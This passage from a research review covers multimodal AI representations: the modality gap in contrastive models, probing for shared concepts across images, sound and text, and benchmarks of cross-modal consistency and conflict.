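Of all the captions, the correct one still scores highest, because the modality coordinate lowers every caption's score by the same amount. But the wolf photograph is much closer to the teapot photograph than to its own caption.

The contrastive loss described earlier compares each photograph only with recordings or captions. In this example, the −0.50 appears in every term and cancels, so minimizing the loss does not directly remove it. This explains how a gap can remain after training, but researchers disagree about what causes the gap in the first place.

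*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews the main explanations for the modality gap. Liang and colleagues, who first described the gap, suggested that each encoder's random starting weights confine its outputs to a narrow cone, and that contrastive training then keeps the two cones apart. Others attribute the gap to the contrastive loss, mismatched training pairs, insufficient training or biases in the information the data contain. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports experiments in which moving the two modalities closer together increased the loss, at least at low temperatures. It also cites evidence that neither the starting weights nor differences between the two kinds of data cause CLIP's gap, and concludes that researchers still lack a detailed account of how it forms.

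### Whether closing the gap helps

Sharma and Saxena tested four ways to reduce the gap in trained models. The first subtracts each modality's average position along the main gap direction. The second removes each vector's coordinate along that direction, and the third does the same, then rescales every vector to length 1. The fourth subtracts each modality's whole average vector, then rescales.

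The effect was measured on three tasks. In classification, the model chooses the class name closest to an image. In standard retrieval, it searches captions for the one that matches an image, or images for the one that matches a caption. In mixed retrieval, it searches a single list containing both images and captions. Both retrieval scores run from 0 to 1.

| Change to the vectors | Classification accuracy | Standard retrieval | Mixed retrieval |
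|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average position along the gap | −2.1 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Remove the gap coordinate | −2.1 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Remove the gap coordinate and rescale | −9.1 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's average vector and rescale | +2.5 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Mixed retrieval improved every time, as expected from the teapot example. In a larger test, its score was close to zero before any change, because other images ranked above an image's correct caption and other captions ranked above a caption's correct image. Standard retrieval got worse every time. Real captions differ slightly in their position along the gap direction, so removing that direction also removes some information about which caption fits.

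Class names also differ along the gap direction, so the gap acted as a small bias for or against each class. Subtracting the average position from the images changed 27% of the classifier's predictions, turning 7.8% of all predictions from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right.

Other studies disagree on whether narrowing the modality gap improves performance. The 2026 paper on the contrastive loss cites work in which a training penalty reduced the gap and improved classification. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) describes a study in which closing the gap helped retrieval in particular, while classification depended more on how evenly the vectors filled the space. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports that narrowing the gap after training can lower performance. Changing the training can also rearrange the rest of the space, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

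Subtracting the averages has a narrower effect on concept boundaries than these results might suggest. Subtracting the same vector from every photograph leaves the distances between photographs unchanged, so without rescaling it can't sharpen the boundary between wolf and dog photographs. It could help that boundary work for captions or sounds, by correcting the kind of offset that put every bark and howl on the "dog" side in the earlier example. But it wouldn't merge the modalities completely. After Sharma and Saxena subtracted the averages, images and text still had distinguishable distributions in 21 of the 23 cases.

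### Perception without a separate encoder

Ogata and Nakashima asked where a model forms concepts if it has no separate encoder for images or sound. The probe tests described earlier used 31 concepts. They took 27 from Lin and colleagues' matched photographs and sounds and added cows, sirens, car horns and door knocks. They compared Gemma 4 12B with several other models.

| Model | Separate encoder | Input | Probe accuracy at the first layer | Probe accuracy in later layers |
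|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | no | photographs | 8.4% | 95.5% at layer 21 |
| EVE | no | photographs | 23.5% | 92.6% at layer 23 |
| Fuyu | no | photographs | 9.7% | 91.3% at layer 32 |
| Qwen3-VL | yes | photographs | 94.2% | not stated |
| Gemma 4 12B | no | recordings | 5.2% | 87.7% at layer 6, then 36.1% at the last layer |
| Qwen2-Audio | yes | recordings | 96.8% | above 97% |

In models with an encoder, a probe can detect concepts from the first layer. Models without one form these concepts in layers that Ogata and Nakashima call a *virtual encoder*. To check whether these layers resemble a real encoder, they used CKA to compare them with DINOv2. The first layers of Gemma 4 12B, which has no encoder, were most similar to DINOv2's first layers, and its later layers were most similar to DINOv2's later ones. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, the first layer was already most similar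 to DINOv2's layer 19. Removing fine detail from the photographs changed Gemma's representations more in the first layer than in the last, which fits the idea that early layers process edges and textures.

For sound, Gemma's similarity to a dedicated audio encoder rose from 0 to 0.89 by layer 4, then fell to 0.23 by the last layer. The model forms a good representation of the sounds early but doesn't maintain it. The noise test described earlier also had a much weaker effect on sounds than on photographs, so the model seems to make less use of sounds.

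Ogata and Nakashima then tested whether the modalities use the same directions inside Gemma. They found the 20 directions along which each modality varied most at each layer, after subtracting its average. If the columns of $U_m$ are those directions for modality $m$, and $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{20}$ are the singular values of $U_m^\top U_{m'}$, the overlap is

$$\text{Overlap}(m,m')=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\sigma_j .$$

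The overlap score is 1 when two modalities vary in the same 20-dimensional subspace and about 0.06 for randomly chosen subspaces. The overlap between images and text started at 0.06 and peaked at 0.53 at layer 19, shortly before the answers stopped depending on the image positions. Sound's overlap with images and with text averaged about 0.15. Sound may fade because it is never represented in the directions that the model uses for language, but the researchers did not test this by changing the representations.

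A model can evidently use pictures without much overlap of this kind. In Chameleon, the overlap between images and text never rose above about 0.09, yet 87% of the time the model correctly judged whether the pictured thing was alive. High overlap also doesn't prove that concepts are shared, because photographs and captions could vary along the same 20 directions even if the direction that meant "wolf" in photographs meant "siren" in captions.

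Ogata and Nakashima trained a new probe for each modality, so their probe scores don't establish whether the modalities share features. Showing that a concept is shared requires a cross-modal probe, which is trained on one modality and tested on another.

### Probes that cross between modalities

CLIP partly passes this kind of test. As in the earlier Russian Blue example, *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) trains a classifier on CLIP's vectors using text in place of images. This works because CLIP is trained to give matching images and text similar vectors, so the result is weaker evidence about models without such training.

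Sounds and images can also become comparable without appearing together in training. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) added sound to a frozen model of text and images without using any sound-image pairs. The resulting model could match sounds with images, with retrieval scores of 0.42 and 0.44 in the two directions. But shared text is not always enough to keep modalities aligned. LanguageBind uses a separate copy of its text encoder for each modality, and those copies diverge during training. When the sound and image copies encoded the same captions, their vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.55.

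Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, ran the cross-modal test on Qwen2.5-Omni, an omni-modal model (a language model that also takes images and sound as input). They gave it 25 examples each of anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness in text, sound and images, then trained probes on one modality and tested them on another, in all six combinations. Every probe did better than the 20% expected by chance. Probes trained on sound scored 55.8% on text, and those trained on images scored 56.8%. In a separate check, moving a probe between two text collections lowered accuracy by 16 points, and changing modality lowered it by a further 26.

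Most of what transferred was whether an emotion is pleasant and how intense it is. Removing those two dimensions reduced accuracy to 17.6%, about chance. Someone who knew only those two things could distinguish joy, calm and sadness, but would have to guess between anger and fear, which are both unpleasant and intense, and so would score at most 80% on average. The model therefore seems to share broad divisions between emotions across modalities, but may not share the finer boundary between anger and fear. A second model, Phi-4-Multimodal, showed the same two-dimensional pattern only partly.

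Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions the probes found. Transfer to text was best at layer 27, but adding a "joy" direction there barely changed how joyful the model's writing was. The average probability of joy assigned by an outside classifier rose by 0.02, the same as with a random direction. Adding joy directions at four earlier layers raised it by 0.55. The researchers describe this as a 26-fold difference, but that figure compares adding directions at four layers with adding one at a single layer. At layer 18 alone, the increase was 0.15, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

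## Whether one model draws the same boundary in every modality

The emotion probes suggest that Qwen2.5-Omni shares broad categories across modalities, but perhaps not fine ones. Researchers can also test for shared concepts without looking inside a model. If a model has one concept of a wolf, it should sort a wolf the same way whether the input is a photograph, a howl or the word "wolf".

### Learning a category from pictures or descriptions

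*The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tests where models place a concept's boundary when the examples leave it open. If a model receives three red cubes, each labelled "dax", the word could mean cubes, red things or only red cubes. People usually assume that shape matters. The researchers gave Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o either photographs of simple objects or descriptions such as "a red cube".

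The study used three tasks. In the first, the model learned one category, then judged objects that matched it only in shape or only in colour. In the second, it learned two categories, such as green cubes and yellow spheres, then classified a yellow cube. In the third, it chose the odd one out from a set in which one object had a different shape and another had a different colour. The score was the share of choices based on shape minus the share based on colour.

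All three models favoured shape overall, usually more strongly with photographs than with descriptions. The difference was significant in every model ($t$ = 12.5, 2.4 and 8.8). These values correspond to about 16%, 1% and 9% of the variation left after accounting for the task, so the effect ranged from large to barely noticeable. The difference was reversed for Claude and GPT-4o in the odd-one-out task, but significantly so only for Claude.

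Models also relied more on colour when it came first in the description, as in "an object that has color red and shape cube", than when shape came first. By the same conversion, word order accounts for 2%, 15% and 9% of the remaining variation. Rewording a description can therefore move the boundary about as much as replacing it with a photograph, so the difference between modalities doesn't show that a model has separate visual and verbal concepts of a cube. Allen and colleagues suggest that models may treat a description as a hint about what matters, since people tend to mention relevant features, while a photograph also shows irrelevant ones.

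Some of the difference may also come from caution. With the reordered descriptions, Claude and GPT-4o did not extend any category to a new object, so they scored 0, the same as a model that uses shape and colour equally.

### The same question in different forms

Other tests use questions with a correct answer. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same questions as text, as pictures of the text and as a mixture of the two. They counted only questions whose text the model could transcribe perfectly, and measured consistency as

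$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i^{\text{text}}=\hat y_i^{\text{image}}=\hat y_i^{\text{mixed}}\big],$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$. Scores ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini, and almost all the models did best with text.

A model can give inconsistent answers across modalities because it makes unrelated mistakes, even if it uses the same concepts in each. On a set of newly written equations, GPT-5-mini solved 98.7% as text, 97.3% as pictures and 95.3% as a mixture of the two. If its mistakes in the three forms were independent, it would get all three right 91.5% of the time. Its measured consistency was 91.9%, so independent mistakes could explain nearly all its disagreements.

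*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also tests sound. Each question gives a context in one modality, such as a recording of a barking dog, and four options in another, such as pictures. The table shows average accuracy over 17 kinds of task, where guessing would score 25%.

| Context and options | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture or video, then text | 76.3% | 88.6% | 95.6% |
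| Text, then pictures or videos | 59.6% | 79.8% | 91.8% |
| Sound, then text | 62.0% | 71.0% | 92.4% |
| Text, then sounds | 55.4% | 64.4% | 91.1% |
| Sound, then pictures or videos | 48.0% | 58.9% | 91.5% |
| Picture or video, then sounds | 50.5% | 60.8% | 86.4% |

Both models did worst when they had to match sounds with pictures directly. This could mean they lack a common concept for the two, but difficulty recognising sounds might be enough to explain it. If Gemini 2.5 Pro named each sound correctly 71.0% of the time, then found the right picture for a name 79.8% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get both steps right on about 57% of questions, close to its actual score of 58.9%.

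One failure is harder to explain this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right name for the sound of a didgeridoo but chose the wrong picture for it.

Fine distinctions seem especially difficult. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni matched animals with their sounds. The model chose the right animal 61% of the time when given a sound and four pictures, but the right sound 38% of the time when given a picture and four sounds. On a similar test with birds, the scores were 29% and 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

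### What differs inside the model

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, looked for the source of inconsistent answers. They used XModBench questions about spatial arrangements and about outside knowledge, such as films, singers and musical genres. Three models answered each question once from a sound and once from an image, choosing from the same four written options. The table shows how often the two answers differed.

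| Model | Outside knowledge | Spatial arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23% | 65% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 61% | 54% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36% | 70% |

Much of the disagreement on spatial questions could come from guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni averaged only 38.4% on XModBench's spatial tasks, and two independent guesses among four options would differ 75% of the time.

Cho and Park examined the hidden state $h$ at the position where the model is about to produce its answer, A, B, C or D. They trained a linear probe to predict the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. Only the differences between the four letters' scores matter, so the probe's weights define at most three independent directions. The researchers call these the *Answer Subspace*. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, the rest of the hidden state is

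$$r=(I-QQ^\top)h .$$

A second probe used $r$ from the sound and the image to predict whether the model's two answers would differ. At the final layer, its balanced accuracy was between 66% and 73%, compared with 50% for chance. Probes restricted to the Answer Subspace scored between 50% and 65%. Two directions in $r$ carried most of the predictive information. Removing the average difference between sound and image changed the probe's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, so these two directions did not simply reflect the modality gap.

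The researchers then shifted the hidden state at a layer about three quarters of the way through each model. The largest shift within the Answer Subspace changed 83% to 100% of the answers. A comparable shift along the two directions that predicted disagreement changed at most 5% of them, about as many as a shift in random directions did.

In a further experiment, Cho and Park started with questions that a model answered the same way from both inputs. Shifting the Answer Subspace for one modality made the answers differ on 77% to 100% of these questions, compared with 5% to 25% when they applied the same shift to both. They conclude that inconsistency arises through misaligned representations of the answer.

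That is nearly true by definition. The Answer Subspace consists of the directions that distinguish A from B, C and D, so moving the state far enough along them for one modality should change that modality's answer. The largest shift was also 40 times the usual spread of values in the subspace, while a shift of twice the usual spread changed only 2% to 11% of answers. The experiment shows how to create disagreement just before the model answers, but not why a model would assign a song and its album cover to different genres. The researchers acknowledge that the directions that predict disagreement may partly reflect how hard a question is.

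### When the modalities conflict

Conflicting inputs show which modality a model favours. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) tested omni-modal models on contradictory inputs and found that all of them favoured images over text and over sound. When all three modalities conflicted, every model followed the sound less than 21% of the time, and most followed it 10% of the time or less.

Text can also override sound when there is no picture. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) gave Gemini and GPT-4o recordings that conflicted with written text. Gemini followed the text in 16.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 23.2%. When the experimenters replaced each recording with a transcript and kept the same cues about which source was reliable, those rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. Poor comprehension can't explain most of this difference, because the models were 97.2% and 92.7% accurate with the recordings alone. This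 is good evidence that a model can understand a recording and still not use it, though the test used speech rather than sounds such as barks.

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, tested other kinds of sound using 500 videos, half with the original soundtrack and half with a soundtrack from another video. They asked the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the images and sounds in each video, then had another AI model score how well the description matched the sounds. The descriptions scored 60% for original soundtracks and 23% for mismatched ones. One mismatched video showed a helicopter flying over a city, while its soundtrack had a baby crying and a child speaking. The model mentioned the child, but also described the sound of the helicopter as "clear and distinct".

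The researchers applied the logit lens to the positions that held the sound. In the last few layers, the nearest vocabulary items included English and Chinese words for things such as horses and keyboards. When the AI judge scored these words instead of the description, the result for mismatched videos was 61.4%. Because the logit lens requires no newly trained probe, this is evidence that sounds and words share some directions. But words collected from many positions have more chances to include the right sound than a short description does, so the difference between 61.4% and 23% probably overstates how much information the model fails to use.

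A second experiment avoids that problem. When the researchers blocked the generated words from drawing on the video in the final layers, descriptions of mismatched sounds improved by roughly half. The blocking added no information about the sounds, so the model must already have had some that it wasn't using. With the original soundtracks, blocking access to the sound lowered the score by only about 10%, which suggests the model often infers sounds from the picture.

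Selvakumar and colleagues suggest that this visual bias comes from earlier training on images and text. They gave the same videos to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that takes images but not sound. Of the words Qwen2.5-Omni used to describe sounds, 85% were among Qwen2.5-VL's three most likely choices. However, Qwen2.5-VL also received the description Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far. Once that description mentions a helicopter, many of the next words are easy to predict, so the figure probably exaggerates how closely the two models match.

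Suharitdamrong and colleagues dispute that vision and sound come together mainly in the deepest layers. In the same version of Qwen2.5-Omni, attention to video rises sharply at layer 31, but most of it goes to a few positions that carry little useful information. When they blocked all text positions from drawing on video or sound from that layer onward, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was almost unchanged, at 42.5% compared with 42.2%. The relevant information had already passed into the words of the question in the middle layers and reached the answer from there.

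Both studies may be right about their own tasks. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, whereas a description may need information from the video for each new word. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also used matching sound and video, so their results don't show where vision overrides a conflicting sound. But they show that the model can use sound when a question requires it, such as a question about what someone said.

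### False claims about sights and sounds

*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the conflict in the question. The experimenters wrote questions about 500 film clips, then changed one detail in each question. For example, a question might mention a man's blue shirt when the shirt in the clip is maroon, then ask about the colour of a woman's dress. The model can choose one of four colours, or answer that a visual detail or an audio detail in the question is wrong.

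| Model | Ordinary questions about sights / sounds | Rejects a false visual detail | Rejects a false audio detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4% / 71.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4% / 69.0% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% / 46.6% | 72.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% / 53.8% | 94.0% | 48.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest proprietary model in these studies, rejected far more false claims than OmniVinci or Qwen2.5-Omni, but it also rejected more true ones, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions. It did much worse on audio details than on visual ones, so the weakness with sound is not limited to older or smaller models.

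The researchers argue that models detect these conflicts internally but don't act on them. Linear probes could often distinguish questions with a false detail from ordinary ones. Some of the probes' success came from wording alone, since a simple classifier that used only the words of the questions scored 73.4% for visual details and 71.4% for audio details. After the researchers removed the information that wording could predict, the probes scored 77% to 81% for vision and 65% to 70% for sound. These ranges exclude one model with implausibly high scores.

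The audio result is weak. Two thirds of the examples were ordinary questions, so if these figures are plain accuracy, a probe that always answered "ordinary" would score 67%. There is better evidence that models detect false visual details but don't act on them.

Nguyen and colleagues also used a small network to read the model's hidden state and raise the probability of rejecting a claim when it detected a conflict. Across eight open models, correct rejections rose from about 11% to 54%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 65% to 52%. They take the overall improvement as evidence that the model has usable information about the conflict. But the network read the original hidden states, which still contained information about the wording of the questions, so some of the improvement may come from that wording.

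Visual interference doesn't explain most of the failures with sound. Removing the video raised Qwen3-Omni's rate of rejecting false audio details by 14.4 points. One other model got worse, and the rest changed by no more than 1 point. Most of these models accept the false written claim about the sound even when there is no video.

### Is the concept missing or unused?

A model that gives different answers for a wolf's howl and a photograph of a wolf may have no concept that links them, or it may have one but fail to use it. In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether putting the sound or picture into words would help. The model describes the input, then answers the question using both its description and the original input.

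This raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on four tests from 56.4% to 64.0%. It also raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B, a newer model, from 27.1% to 40.5% on OmniBench, a test that combines images and sound. Letting Gemma reconsider its answer without this method raised accuracy only to 31.4%, so extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain. Replacing the original input with the description lowered accuracy, so the original input still mattered.

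In another comparison, the model's own descriptions of the sounds improved accuracy by up to 8 points, while correct descriptions supplied by the experimenters improved it by 13. The model therefore had much of the useful information, but its descriptions left some out or got it wrong. Two methods that reduce the modality gap barely changed the results, which suggests moving the modalities closer together is not enough to make a model use them equally.

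These results favour the view that models often fail to use information they have. They don't show that sounds and pictures activate the same concept, because a model can translate between modalities without abstract concepts. Jackson and colleagues' simulated networks did this without a hub.

The logit-lens results of Selvakumar and colleagues are better evidence of sharing, at least between words and common sounds. Together with the improvement after blocking the video, they suggest that the model has a concept of a horse's neigh but can fail to use it when the picture shows something else. Bird calls seem different, because Qwen2.5-Omni did little better than chance at matching them with pictures, even though nothing in the question conflicted with the sound. It may be unable to tell the calls apart, or it may tell them apart but not link them to the right birds.

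Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by asking a model to name each bird from its call, name it from its picture, and match the call to the picture. If the model names both correctly but fails to match them, the problem is in connecting sound to image, as it seems to be for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the didgeridoo. XModBench already presents each item in all six combinations of modalities, but Wang and colleagues mainly report average accuracy, which doesn't show how often a model fails this way.
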